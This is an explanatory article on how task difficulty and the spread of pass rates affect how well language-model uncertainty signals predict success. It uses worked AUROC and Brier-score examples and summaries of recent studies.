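# How task difficulty changes how well a language model's uncertainty predicts its success

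## Uncertainty signals, success rates and how prediction is scored

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same question can therefore give different answers, one right and one wrong. Researchers estimate when a model is likely to be wrong using uncertainty signals, which are numbers such as how widely the probabilities are spread or how often the answer changes between runs. A recurring claim is that these signals work well on tasks the model almost always or almost never solves, and much less well on the tasks in between.

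Suppose a model attempts three tasks twenty times each and solves task A 19 times, task B 10 times and task C once. Someone who knows only these counts can bet on success at A and failure at C and win 19 bets out of 20 on each, but can win only half the bets on B. An uncertainty signal could help in different ways. If the model shows more doubt on C than on A, an observer who hasn't seen the counts can tell which of the two tasks to hand to a person. A signal that looks the same in all twenty attempts at B can't identify the ten that failed, and catching the one failure on A requires a signal that stands out in that run alone.

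### Where the signals come from

The cheapest signals use probabilities that the model has already computed while writing. Token entropy measures how spread out they are. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, take the 20 most probable tokens at a position, rescale their probabilities p₁ to p₂₀ so that they sum to 1, and compute

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in bits. If one token holds all the probability, H is 0. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, a 90–10 split gives 0.47 bits, and twenty equally likely tokens give the maximum of 4.32. The average of H over all tokens in a response is the token entropy of that response.

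*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers entropy alongside simpler measures of the same distribution, including the logarithm of the top token's probability and the logit gap. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability, and the gap is the top token's logit minus that of a lower-ranked token, the twentieth in the paper's main comparison. A strong runner-up lowers the top token's probability, but the logit gap can stay wide if the twentieth token has a much lower logit. The score for a response is again an average over its tokens, so it depends partly on the form of the text. In all five models examined, digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher certainty than word-like text, so a response full of formulas can look more certain than one in prose whether or not it is right.

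Answer entropy is calculated from a model's answers to the same question over repeated runs. Suppose that in ten runs, seven answers agree, two agree on something else and one differs from the rest. The same formula, with the shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in place of token probabilities, gives 1.16 bits. Ten identical answers would give 0. A cruder alternative is the share of the most common answer, here 0.7. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Paris" and "It is Paris" are the same answer in different words. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes semantic entropy, which handles this by having a second model group the answers by meaning. The entropy is then calculated over the groups, each weighted by the probabilities that the original model gave to the answers in it.

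Researchers can also ask a model directly how confident it is. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instructs a model to give a probability between 0 and 1 that it can solve a question, whereas earlier work usually asked about a finished answer. In a variant called P(True), the model may reply only Yes or No, and the probability it assigns to Yes serves as its confidence. Models can also state their confidence in words, which must then be converted to numbers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiled a dictionary of 115 such expressions from human ratings and found that models often attach much less uncertainty to a word like "possible" than people do, so a conversion based on human usage adds error.

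A trained probe predicts success from the model's activations, the numbers each layer uses to represent the input, rather than from text. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) record the activations at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins, and fit a weighted sum of them to the model's known results on other problems. They minimise squared error when predicting a success rate and use logistic regression when predicting a single right-or-wrong outcome. They choose the layer and token position by cross-validation. The probe takes almost no compute to run, but it requires access to the model's internals, and someone has to collect the results used to train it.

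Token entropy is computed separately for each attempt, while answer entropy is computed over a batch of attempts that all share one value. A probe applied before the answer begins also gives the same result whichever answer follows, and a confidence that the model states in advance cannot depend on how the attempt turns out. An observer can use these last three signals to learn about the task, but not to predict which attempts at it will fail.

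### Difficult for whom?

Researchers measure a task's difficulty for people by how well people do on it. Lugoloobi and colleagues, for example, use about 4,000 competition problems whose difficulty ratings come from the performance of secondary school students. For a population of language models, the usual tool is item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty. The probability of a correct answer rises with ability and reaches 0.5 where ability equals difficulty. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), these difficulties stay on a common scale even when different models have answered different items, whereas raw pass rates do not. For a single model, a task's difficulty is one minus the pass rate, which is the share of repeated attempts at the task that the model gets right.

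Difficulty for people and difficulty for models match less closely than one might expect. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used item response theory to estimate question difficulty from the answers of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. Most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little or no positive correlation with these estimates. The highest correlation was 0.56, for the length of the answer in a set of mathematics problems. Word puzzles show mismatches in both directions. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test on Dutch puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments had missed. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), people found the word "loll" 83.4% of the time, but the models missed it 98.3% of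 the time.

The pass rate is the right measure of difficulty here because an uncertainty signal comes from one model and is meant to predict that model's success. People would rate some of the model's easiest tasks as hard. Population difficulty can also mislead, because an item that half of all models solve may be one that half of them always solve and the other half never do, in which case the outcome isn't in doubt for any single model.

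Yang and colleagues use the term "expected accuracy" for the underlying probability μ that a new attempt is correct. It applies to a fixed prompt, fixed sampling settings and a fixed length limit. Without any randomness, every task would have a pass rate of 0 or 1. An extreme-success task has a pass rate near 1 for the model being tested, an extreme-failure task has one near 0, and an intermediate task falls between them. Studies use different cutoffs for these categories.

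The studies also differ in how many attempts they run per problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran five on their largest model and 50 on smaller ones, Yang and colleagues ran 100, and Zhou and colleagues ran up to 256. For a task with success rate μ, the observed share of successes in k independent attempts has a standard error of √(μ(1−μ)/k). When μ = 0.5, the standard error is 0.25 with four attempts, 0.18 with eight and 0.03 with 256.

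Four attempts are too few for a reliable label. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, notes that a true success rate of 0.5 produces at least three successes in four attempts with probability 0.31, and at least six in eight with probability 0.14. Bulut took 148 ambiguous cases, with one to three successes in four attempts, and extended each to eight. Fifty-five ended with two or fewer successes, 38 with six or more, and 55 with three to five. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found similar noise in the rate at which responses meet a grading criterion. Two separate batches of eight responses gave the same count for only 61% to 77% of criteria.

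The textbook error bar, 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured pass rate, shrinks to zero width when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. This would imply certainty about the true pass rate even after only four attempts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which don't have this problem. At the 95% level, the Wilson interval gives the following ranges for the true pass rate.

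| Attempts | If half succeed | If none succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% to 85% | 0% to 49% |
| 8 | 22% to 78% | 0% to 32% |
| 256 | 44% to 56% | 0% to 1.5% |

A model may fail all four attempts at a task that it solves a third of the time, so a study that sorts tasks on four attempts will put some intermediate tasks among the extreme failures. Even 19 successes in 20, as on task A, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 76% to 99%. More attempts make the estimate more precise, but they never establish that a task is impossible for a model. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) observes that with n attempts, any pass rate below 1/n will probably look like zero.

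### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure of how well a signal ranks attempts is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one success and one failure at random. AUROC is the probability that the success has the better score, with half credit for a tie; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (For entropy, the better score is the lower one.)

Suppose five attempts have confidence scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the attempts at 0.6 and 0.2 fail. Pairing each of the three successes with each of the two failures gives six pairs. The success has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the failure at 0.6 had scored 0.7 instead, it would have tied with the success at 0.7 and still scored higher than the one at 0.4. A tie counts as half, so AUROC would have been 4.5/6, or 0.75. Pooled AUROC is computed over the attempts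 at all tasks together, so it includes both pairs from the same task and pairs from different tasks.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their values. Scores are calibrated if 70% of attempts scored 0.7 succeed, and likewise for every other value. The Brier score reflects both order and calibration. It is the average squared difference between score and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and lower is better. For the five attempts it is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04)/5, or about 0.17.

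Dividing all five scores by ten keeps their order, so AUROC is still 0.83, but the Brier score rises to 0.52 because the scores are now between 0.02 and 0.09 while 60% of the attempts succeed. Giving every attempt a score of 0.6 instead makes the calibration perfect, since three of the five succeed, but lowers AUROC to 0.5.

In practice, uncertainty signals are often better at ranking answers by their chance of being correct than at estimating that chance, because nothing ties their scale to a frequency of success. A token probability estimates how likely the next piece of text is, and a correct answer can still consist of improbable words. Ou and colleagues tested perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer's tokens were to the model that wrote it, on trivia questions with a small Qwen3 model. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.71 and an expected calibration error, the average gap between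 score and success rate, of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Rescaling can correct much of this if some labelled results are available. Yang and colleagues use isotonic regression, which changes scores without reversing the order of any two. For Qwen3-8B on hard factual questions, it lowered the Brier score of P(True) from 0.60 to 0.03. Lowering every score already helps a great deal on questions that a model mostly fails, so this improvement is less impressive than it sounds.

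The Brier scores in that experiment compare confidence with each question's pass rate instead of the outcome of a single response. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a confidence fixed before the response, the expected per-response score exceeds the per-question score by the average of μ(1−μ), where μ is a question's pass rate. A forecaster who gave the exact pass rates for tasks A, B and C would have a per-question Brier score of 0 on all three, but would average 0.05 on A and C and 0.25 on B when scored against single responses.

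### Two versions of the claim

The claim that uncertainty works best at the extremes can be about tasks or about attempts. In the version about tasks, the sorting version, uncertainty signals separate tasks the model almost always solves from tasks it almost always fails, but are much less useful for placing the tasks in between. Evidence for this version would be a signal that is reliably lower on tasks like A than on tasks like C, with its values for tasks like B scattered across the range.

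The outcome version is the more demanding claim that a signal predicts individual outcomes better inside the extreme bands than inside the intermediate band. The signal would have to separate the one failure on A from the nineteen successes more clearly than it separates the ten failures on B from B's successes.

The sorting version can be true while the outcome version is false. A signal with one fixed value per task, low for A and high for C, would sort those two perfectly but have an AUROC of 0.5 within each task. A high hit rate in an extreme band does not establish the outcome version either, since always predicting success on A is right 95% of the time without any signal. AUROC within each band is a fairer test, but a band from 0.9 to 1 still contains tasks with different pass rates, so a signal can score above 0.5 there by telling the tasks apart, even if it detects nothing about individual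 attempts.

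## Why the spread of success rates limits prediction

A difficulty baseline predicts success from which task a model is attempting, without using any information about the attempt itself. The simplest one scores every attempt with the task's pass rate. On tasks A, B and C, with 19, 10 and 1 successes in twenty attempts each, this baseline has a pooled AUROC of 0.90, even though it can't distinguish between attempts at the same task. The highest AUROC a difficulty baseline can reach depends only on the distribution of pass rates. An uncertainty signal that scores no higher may be picking up only difficulty.

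### Same-task and different-task pairs

The sixty attempts at A, B and C contain 30 successes and 30 failures, which form 900 success-failure pairs. In 138 of these pairs, both attempts belong to the same task (19 × 1 for A, 10 × 10 for B and 1 × 19 for C). The baseline gives both attempts the same score, so each of these pairs is a tie and counts as half, for a total of 69. In 741 of the other 762 pairs, the success comes from the task with the higher pass rate, so the baseline ranks them correctly. Its AUROC is therefore (69 + 741)/900 = 0.90.

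The same split works for any signal:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × between-task AUROC

Here w is the share of success–failure pairs in which both members come from the same task, 138/900 or 0.15 in the example. The within-task part weights each task by its number of pairs, so B, with 100 of the 138 pairs, counts most. Bulut uses this decomposition for reasoning problems, and *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps.

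A difficulty baseline has a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every same-task pair is a tie. If a study runs only one attempt per task, there are no same-task pairs, so w is 0 and pooled AUROC measures only the between-task part. In that case, even a high pooled AUROC can't show by itself that the signal detects anything about individual attempts.

Running more attempts makes the within-task part measurable but hardly changes its weight, w, in the pooled score. If each of T tasks gets the same number of attempts, w equals the average of p(1−p) divided by Tμ(1−μ), where p is a task's observed pass rate and μ is the mean pass rate across tasks. This is at most 1/T. With 500 tasks, same-task pairs therefore make up at most 0.2% of the total, however many attempts each task gets. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a share of 0.07% for 500 coding tasks with ten attempts each, and 0.003%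 in a collection of 6,306 tasks. On the smaller mathematics and science benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues used, the average share was just under 1%.

When same-task pairs have a weight of 0.07%, improving the within-task ranking from chance to perfect would raise pooled AUROC by about 0.0003 if the between-task ranking stayed the same. In practice the between-task ranking would change too, because a signal that detects bad attempts also helps to rank attempts at different tasks. The between-task part can therefore contain information about attempts as well as difficulty. A high pooled AUROC could come from a signal that tracks task difficulty or from one that detects bad attempts, and researchers have to look at same-task pairs separately to find out which.

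Researchers often score an attempt by the pass rate of the other attempts at the task, to keep its own outcome out of the score, but this distorts within-task AUROC. On task B, each success gets a score of 9/19 and each failure gets 10/19. Every failure then outranks every success, and the within-task AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5, as Bulut points out. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoid this by leaving the attempt out only when they compute pooled AUROC. On about 80,000 attempts at coding tasks by three Llama 3 models, their baseline had an AUROC of 0.945 pooled and 0.5 within tasks.

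### The highest AUROC that difficulty alone can reach

Suppose a model attempts two randomly drawn tasks once each, with pass rate h on the easier task and l on the harder one. It passes only the easier task with probability h(1−l) and only the harder task with probability l(1−h). A baseline that ranks the attempts by pass rate is right in the first case and wrong in the second.

The difference between these probabilities is h − l. Averaged over all draws, this is E|p−p′|, the mean gap between the pass rates of two random tasks. The sum of the two probabilities averages 2μ(1−μ), the chance that two random attempts give one success and one failure. AUROC is the correctly ranked share of such pairs, which is one half plus the difference divided by twice the sum:

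highest AUROC = 1/2 + E|p−p′| / (4μ(1−μ))

No other score that is fixed for each task can do better, because reversing the order of two tasks would replace the larger probability with the smaller one. For A, B and C, E|p−p′| is 0.4 and μ is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.90, the same value as counting the pairs gives.

The values below are worked examples. In the first row, half of all draws contain one task from each group, with a gap of 0.9, and the other half contain two tasks from the same group, with no gap, so the mean gap is 0.45.

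| Pass rates of the tasks | Mean gap | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Half at 0.95, half at 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Half at 0.6, half at 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| The middle half of these, 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| The outer halves, 0 to 0.25 and 0.75 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Spread evenly from 0.9 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.53 |

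If pass rates are evenly spread, a perfect measure of task difficulty has an AUROC of 0.83 across all tasks, 0.92 on the easiest and hardest tasks, and 0.67 on intermediate ones. The measure is the same in each case and contains no information about individual attempts. If a study finds a higher AUROC on extreme tasks than on intermediate ones, the difference may therefore be due entirely to the spread of pass rates.

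Most of the advantage of extreme success rates comes from putting both ends in one group, so that easy tasks can be compared with hard ones. For success rates between 0.9 and 1 alone, the limit is only 0.68, though this is still well above the 0.53 for a band of the same width in the middle. Failure rates between 0 and 10% differ by large factors, so failures are concentrated on the harder tasks in that band, whereas failure rates of 45% and 55% are nearly the same.

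Medical statisticians know the same limit from predicting illness. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) simulated 100,000 people whose stated risks were exactly right and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. AUROC was 0.83 when the risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in the table, 0.93 when they were bunched at both ends, and 0.67 when they followed a bell curve around the middle. For risks spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75, van Dalen lists 0.72, but the formula gives 0.67. This is probably a misprint, because van Dalen also lists 0.72 for the range from 0 to 0.5, where it is correct.

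According to *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (2021), AUROC rises almost linearly with the standard deviation of the risks. *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (2023) notes that it reaches 1 only if every risk is 0 or 1. Statisticians also compare hospitals using the expected AUROC, which is the AUROC a model would have if its predicted risks were true (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, 2019). If the expected AUROC drops at a new hospital, the patients there have more similar risks, and the lower AUROC is not evidence that the model's predictions have become less accurate.

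The limit applies only to scores that are fixed for each task. A signal that depends on the attempt can exceed it, so a pooled AUROC clearly above the limit would be evidence that the signal contains information about individual attempts. This test requires the true pass rates. Observed pass rates vary more than true ones because they include the luck of a few attempts, so using them in the formula gives too high a limit. If every task had a true pass rate of 0.5, the correct limit would be 0.5, but pass rates measured on four attempts per task would give 0.77.

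Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed data from tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with about four attempts for each model and task. They split the data into 18 groups by domain, model and agent set-up. The limit calculated from observed pass rates had a median of 0.954, while a baseline using only the other attempts at the task had a median of 0.855. The true limit probably lies between these figures, because the first is an overestimate and the second is too low, since three other attempts give a poor estimate of a pass rate. Baselines that use only other attempts are already strong. Bulut measured AUROCs of 0.87 for them on DeepSeek-R1's mathematics solutions and 0.92 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

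### What remains uncertain about a single attempt

A forecaster who knows a task's exact pass rate p still has an expected Brier score of p(1−p) on single attempts, as with tasks A, B and C earlier. Only information about the particular attempt can reduce it. The outcome entropy, −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), also measures this uncertainty.

| Pass rate | Usual outcome | How often it occurs | Remaining Brier score | Outcome entropy |
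|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Failure | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.29 bits |
| 0.5 | Neither | 50% | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| 0.95 | Success | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.29 bits |

Outcome entropy depends only on whether each attempt succeeds, so a model that gives twenty different wrong answers to a question has an observed outcome entropy of 0. Its answer entropy is high, because answer entropy measures how much the answers themselves vary.

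*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates chance variation between attempts from differences between tasks. It models each attempt as succeeding with probability p, the task's pass rate. For one attempt at a random task, the variance of the outcome is μ(1−μ), where μ is the mean pass rate. This equals the variance of the pass rates plus the average of p(1−p). If half the tasks have a pass rate of 0.95 and half 0.05, these two terms are 0.2025 and 0.0475, so knowing the task removes 81% of the variance. With pass rates of 0.6 and 0.4, they are 0.01 and 0.24, and knowing the task removes only 4%. Repeating the attempts makes the measured pass rates more precise but doesn't change the spread of the true pass rates.

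When a model almost always passes or almost always fails a task, it is hard to predict the result more accurately than by always guessing the usual outcome, even with an informative signal. At a pass rate of 0.95, a warning should change a prediction of success only if it raises the chance of failure from 5% to more than 50%. To do that, it must occur more than 19 times as often among failures as among successes. At a pass rate of 0.5, any warning that is more common among failures is enough.

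Suppose a warning appears on 60% of failures and 5% of successes, whatever the task. Its AUROC within each task is then 0.78. In 100 attempts at a task with a pass rate of 0.5, the warning appears on average on 30 of the 50 failures and 2.5 of the 50 successes. Predicting failure whenever it appears raises accuracy from 50% to 77.5%. At a pass rate of 0.95, it appears on average on three of the five failures and 4.75 of the 95 successes. Most attempts with the warning still succeed, so the most accurate strategy is to predict success every time, which gives 95% accuracy. The warning is still informative even though it can't improve accuracy here, since about 39% of attempts with the warning fail, compared with 5% of all attempts.

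### Few failures make AUROC noisy

Within-task AUROC can change a lot with a single attempt when a model almost always passes or almost always fails a task, because there are few examples of the rarer outcome. For example, 100 attempts with five failures form 475 pairs of one failure and one success, and each failure appears in 95 of them. Moving one failure from the bottom of the ranking to the top therefore changes AUROC by 0.2. With 50 failures and 50 successes, the same move changes it by only 0.02.

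If a signal contains no information and has no ties, the AUROC for F failures and S successes has a standard deviation of

√((F + S + 1) / (12FS))

For an uninformative signal on a single task, the formula that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use gives the AUROC a standard error of 0.13 with five failures and 95 successes, and 0.06 with an even split of 100 attempts. Such a signal will often have an AUROC between about 0.24 and 0.76 in the first case, and between 0.39 and 0.61 in the second. Matching the precision of 100 attempts at a pass rate of 0.5 takes about 520 attempts at a pass rate of 0.95. On Task A, which has one failure in twenty attempts, the AUROC depends only on where that failure falls in the ranking, so an uninformative signal gets a perfect 1.0 one time in twenty.

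Many tasks with pass rates near 0 or 1 don't yield an AUROC, because calculating one requires at least one success and one failure. With r attempts at a pass rate of p, the chance of getting both is 1 − pʳ − (1−p)ʳ. With four attempts, that is 88% at a pass rate of 0.5 and 19% at 0.95. In the five collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, between 22% and 41% of model–task pairs had both outcomes. The extreme tasks that remain in such an analysis are mostly those on which the rarer outcome happened to occur.

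Averaging over tasks reduces the noise, but the result depends on the weights. Weighting by pairs gives the task with five failures a weight of 475 and the evenly split task a weight of 2,500, so tasks of intermediate difficulty count most. Weighting tasks equally gives more influence to the noisiest estimates. Precision is limited even with many tasks. In one analysis of a coding model with ten attempts at each task, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated that the smallest within-task AUROC they could reliably distinguish from chance was about 0.55.

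Partial pooling is another remedy, but it introduces some bias. Van Klaveren and colleagues simulated 40 hospitals with 200 patients each and a typical death rate of about 15%. AUROCs calculated separately for each hospital had an average standard deviation of 0.048. A model that pulled the hospitals' estimates towards the overall pattern reduced this to 0.023, but overestimated the lowest true AUROCs by about 0.05. The same method would make estimates for extreme tasks more stable by pulling them towards those for other tasks, which is unhelpful if the question is whether extreme tasks differ from the rest.

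### Mixing models and benchmarks

Pooling attempts by different models adds another source of easy comparisons. Suppose one model solves each task 80% of the time and another solves each task 20% of the time. A score that identifies only the model has an AUROC of 0.5 within each model's attempts and 0.80 when the attempts are pooled. The formula for the limit still applies if it uses a pass rate for each combination of model and task.

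Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, demonstrated the effect on real data. They wanted to predict how hard a task is before any agent (a model combined with the software through which it acts) attempts it. They collected outcomes from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, and used item response theory to fit an ability for every agent and a difficulty for every task. Each attempt's score was the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. They then kept the abilities and replaced the fitted difficulties with poor substitutes.

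| Difficulty given to each task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the observed outcomes | 0.937 |
| Average for the task's benchmark | 0.806 |
| The same constant for every task | 0.715 |
| Difficulties shuffled among tasks | 0.610 |

If every task is assigned the same difficulty, the score ranks a success above a failure whenever the agent that succeeded has the higher ability. The agents date from 2023 to 2026 and differ so much in ability that this alone gives an AUROC of 0.715. Shuffled difficulties give a lower AUROC because they add noise to the ranking by ability. Benchmark averages raise it to 0.806 because some benchmarks are easier than others, but they don't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Someone who saw only the 0.806 could easily mistake it for evidence of good predictions of task difficulty.

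The size of the effect depends on how much the models differ. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted success on LiveClawBench, a collection of agent tasks attempted by 17 models. Using only the model's identity gave an AUROC of 0.568. Using a broad difficulty rating and subject label for each task instead gave 0.826, and adding the model's identity raised this to 0.845.

Pooling benchmarks can also lower AUROC. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports results for the four parts of a benchmark separately because the pooled figure depends partly on whether uncertainty scores happen to be higher on the harder parts. For instance, text full of formulas tends to have high token certainty. If the harder of two parts is mathematics, its wrong answers may look more certain than right answers in the other part, and the pooled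 AUROC can fall below the AUROC in either part.

Krsteski and Meyer removed both effects by leaving agent ability out of the score and standardising difficulty within each benchmark. They scored the predictions with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of difficulty is right and about 0 if it is random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its reasoning about each task, and they used a small Qwen model to calculate the token entropy of that text. Predictions from this entropy had a correlation of 0.19 with fitted difficulty, compared with 0.09 for the length of the task description. Combining entropy from five models with other features of the task raised the correlation to 0.40, but it fell to 0.23 on benchmarks that the predictor had not been trained on. The entropy came from models reading about the tasks, so these results don't show how well an agent's own uncertainty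 during an attempt would work as a predictor.

Some tasks are hard for reasons that their descriptions don't reveal. Agents solved one of the coding tasks, django-14725, only 9% of the time, although Krsteski and Meyer's predictor rated it close to average. An OpenAI audit had flagged the task because its prompt left out information needed for a correct solution.

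## Tests that compare extreme tasks with intermediate ones

A direct test of the claim would run a model many times on each task, sort the tasks by pass rate, and measure an uncertainty signal separately on extreme successes, extreme failures and intermediate tasks. No published study appears to have done this across mathematics, coding and knowledge questions. Zhou and colleagues came closest, collecting 512 responses from each of five models to each of 258 mathematics and science questions.

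Some tasks do have intermediate success rates, so they can be tested. Bulut ran four more attempts on each of the 148 ambiguous cases described earlier, and 58% of the cases had between one and three successes in those new attempts. If every case had a true success rate of either 5% or 95%, only about 19% would have had that result.

### Ranking questions and ranking answers

The five models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 4-E4B, Gemma 4-26B and GPT-OSS-20B. Sixty of the questions came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and 198 came from GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. Zhou and colleagues scored each response by its average certainty per token, using four measures: the logit gap, the logarithm of the top token's probability, negative entropy, and self-certainty. Self-certainty is the average of −log p over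 the 20 most probable tokens, so it is high when the tokens below the top one have very low probabilities.

They calculated within-task AUROC for every question that a model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly, then averaged the results with equal weight. To measure between-task ranking, they averaged the certainty of all responses to each question and compared every pair of questions with different pass rates. The score is the share of pairs in which the question with the higher pass rate also has the higher average certainty. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect measure of difficulty would score 1 however the pass rates were distributed, so the ceiling on AUROC from the previous section doesn't apply here.

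| Certainty measure | Within-task AUROC | Between-task ranking, all questions | Between-task ranking, questions with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 | 0.666 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 | 0.661 |
| Entropy (reversed) | 0.532 | 0.664 | 0.608 |
| Top token's log probability | 0.528 | 0.659 | 0.606 |

On the full set of questions, scores for between-task ranking were higher than within-task AUROC in all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and uncertainty measure, but the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only 34. Entropy and the top token's probability barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones to the same question, except on Gemma 4-E4B, where both had an AUROC of about 0.67.

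The figures 0.740 and 0.615 aren't quite comparable, because the first uses averages over hundreds of responses and the second uses single responses. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared single responses for both. With the logit gap, a right answer had higher certainty than a wrong answer to a different question 80.1% of the time, but only 58.3% of the time when the wrong answer was to the same question. The 80.1% figure is higher than 0.740 because most pairs of a right and a wrong answer come from questions with very different pass rates, whereas the between-task ranking gives equal weight to pairs of questions with nearly the same pass rate. Pooled AUROC was 0.799, and reporting it alone would have hidden the weak within-task result.

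### Leaving out questions with only one outcome

For the last column of the table, Zhou and colleagues removed the questions that each model had always answered correctly or always answered wrongly, which left 865 of the 1,290 combinations of model and question. Within-task AUROC stayed the same because it had never included the removed combinations. Between-task ranking by the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666, so its lead over within-task AUROC shrank from 0.125 to 0.051, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.112. Self-certainty gave a similar result. Entropy and the top token's probability kept leads of about 0.08, with intervals above zero.

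Part of certainty's success at ranking questions therefore came from questions on which the model never varied, as the sorting version predicts. Certainty may be no noisier as a measure of difficulty for the remaining questions, because their pass rates are closer together, which makes them harder to rank with any noisy measure. Suppose a question's average certainty equals its pass rate plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Two questions with pass rates of 0.95 and 0.05 will then be in the right order 98% of the time, but two with pass rates of 0.6 and 0.4 only 68% of the time.

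The test also keeps many tasks that are very easy or very hard for the model. A model with a true success rate of 99% on a question will almost certainly fail at least once in 512 attempts, so the remaining questions can have pass rates from below 1% to above 99%. How well certainty ranks questions with pass rates between, say, 20% and 80% is still unknown, and the drop in that range could be larger.

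The average also hides large differences between models. These are the results for the logit gap:

| Model | Between-task, all questions | Between-task, both outcomes | Within-task, equal weights | Within-task, weighted by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.764 | 0.730 | 0.674 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.758 | 0.734 | 0.647 | 0.642 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.776 | 0.745 | 0.656 | 0.619 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.732 | 0.498 | 0.568 | 0.498 |
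| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.668 | 0.621 | 0.529 | 0.526 |
| Average | 0.740 | 0.666 | 0.615 | 0.583 |

Gemma 4-26B, the strongest of the five models, accounts for almost two thirds of the average fall in between-task ranking. Majority voting over its answers solved 93% of AIME 2024 and 97% of AIME 2025, so it probably had both successes and failures on only a few AIME questions, and its estimate is very imprecise. The average for the other four models fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The ranking also fell more on AIME 2024 (from 0.759 to 0.614) than on AIME 2025 (from 0.783 to 0.765), but each benchmark has only 30 questions.

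### Difficulty ratings on an economics exam

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) asked models directly how hard problems were. The exam had 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verifiable answer. Each problem had a plain version and one with an irrelevant passage added. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without one. The temperature was set to zero, which removes most of the randomness in choosing tokens. Another model, Grok 4.3, scored the resulting 45,402 responses, and a second judge agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.

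In separate conversations, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The ratings had a mean of 5.88 and covered nearly the whole scale, but their correlation with accuracy on the plain problems was only −0.185. Akimitsu divided 2,157 model-problem pairs into four groups by rating. The groups differ in size because many ratings were tied. In the table, "never solved" means the model failed all ten attempts at the plain version. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives approximate accuracy on the problems the model solved at least once.

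| Model's rating of the problem | Accuracy | Never solved | Accuracy if solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 14.2% | 78% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 12.8% | 78% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 20.4% | 75% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 42.3% | 66% |

Accuracy is flat across the lower half of the ratings and then drops sharply in the top group. Much of that drop comes from problems that the model never solves. Between the second group and the top one, accuracy falls by 30 percentage points overall, but by only about 12 points on problems that the model solved at least once. A high rating is therefore mainly a sign that the model may never solve a problem, and is a much weaker guide to how often it will solve a problem that it can sometimes solve.

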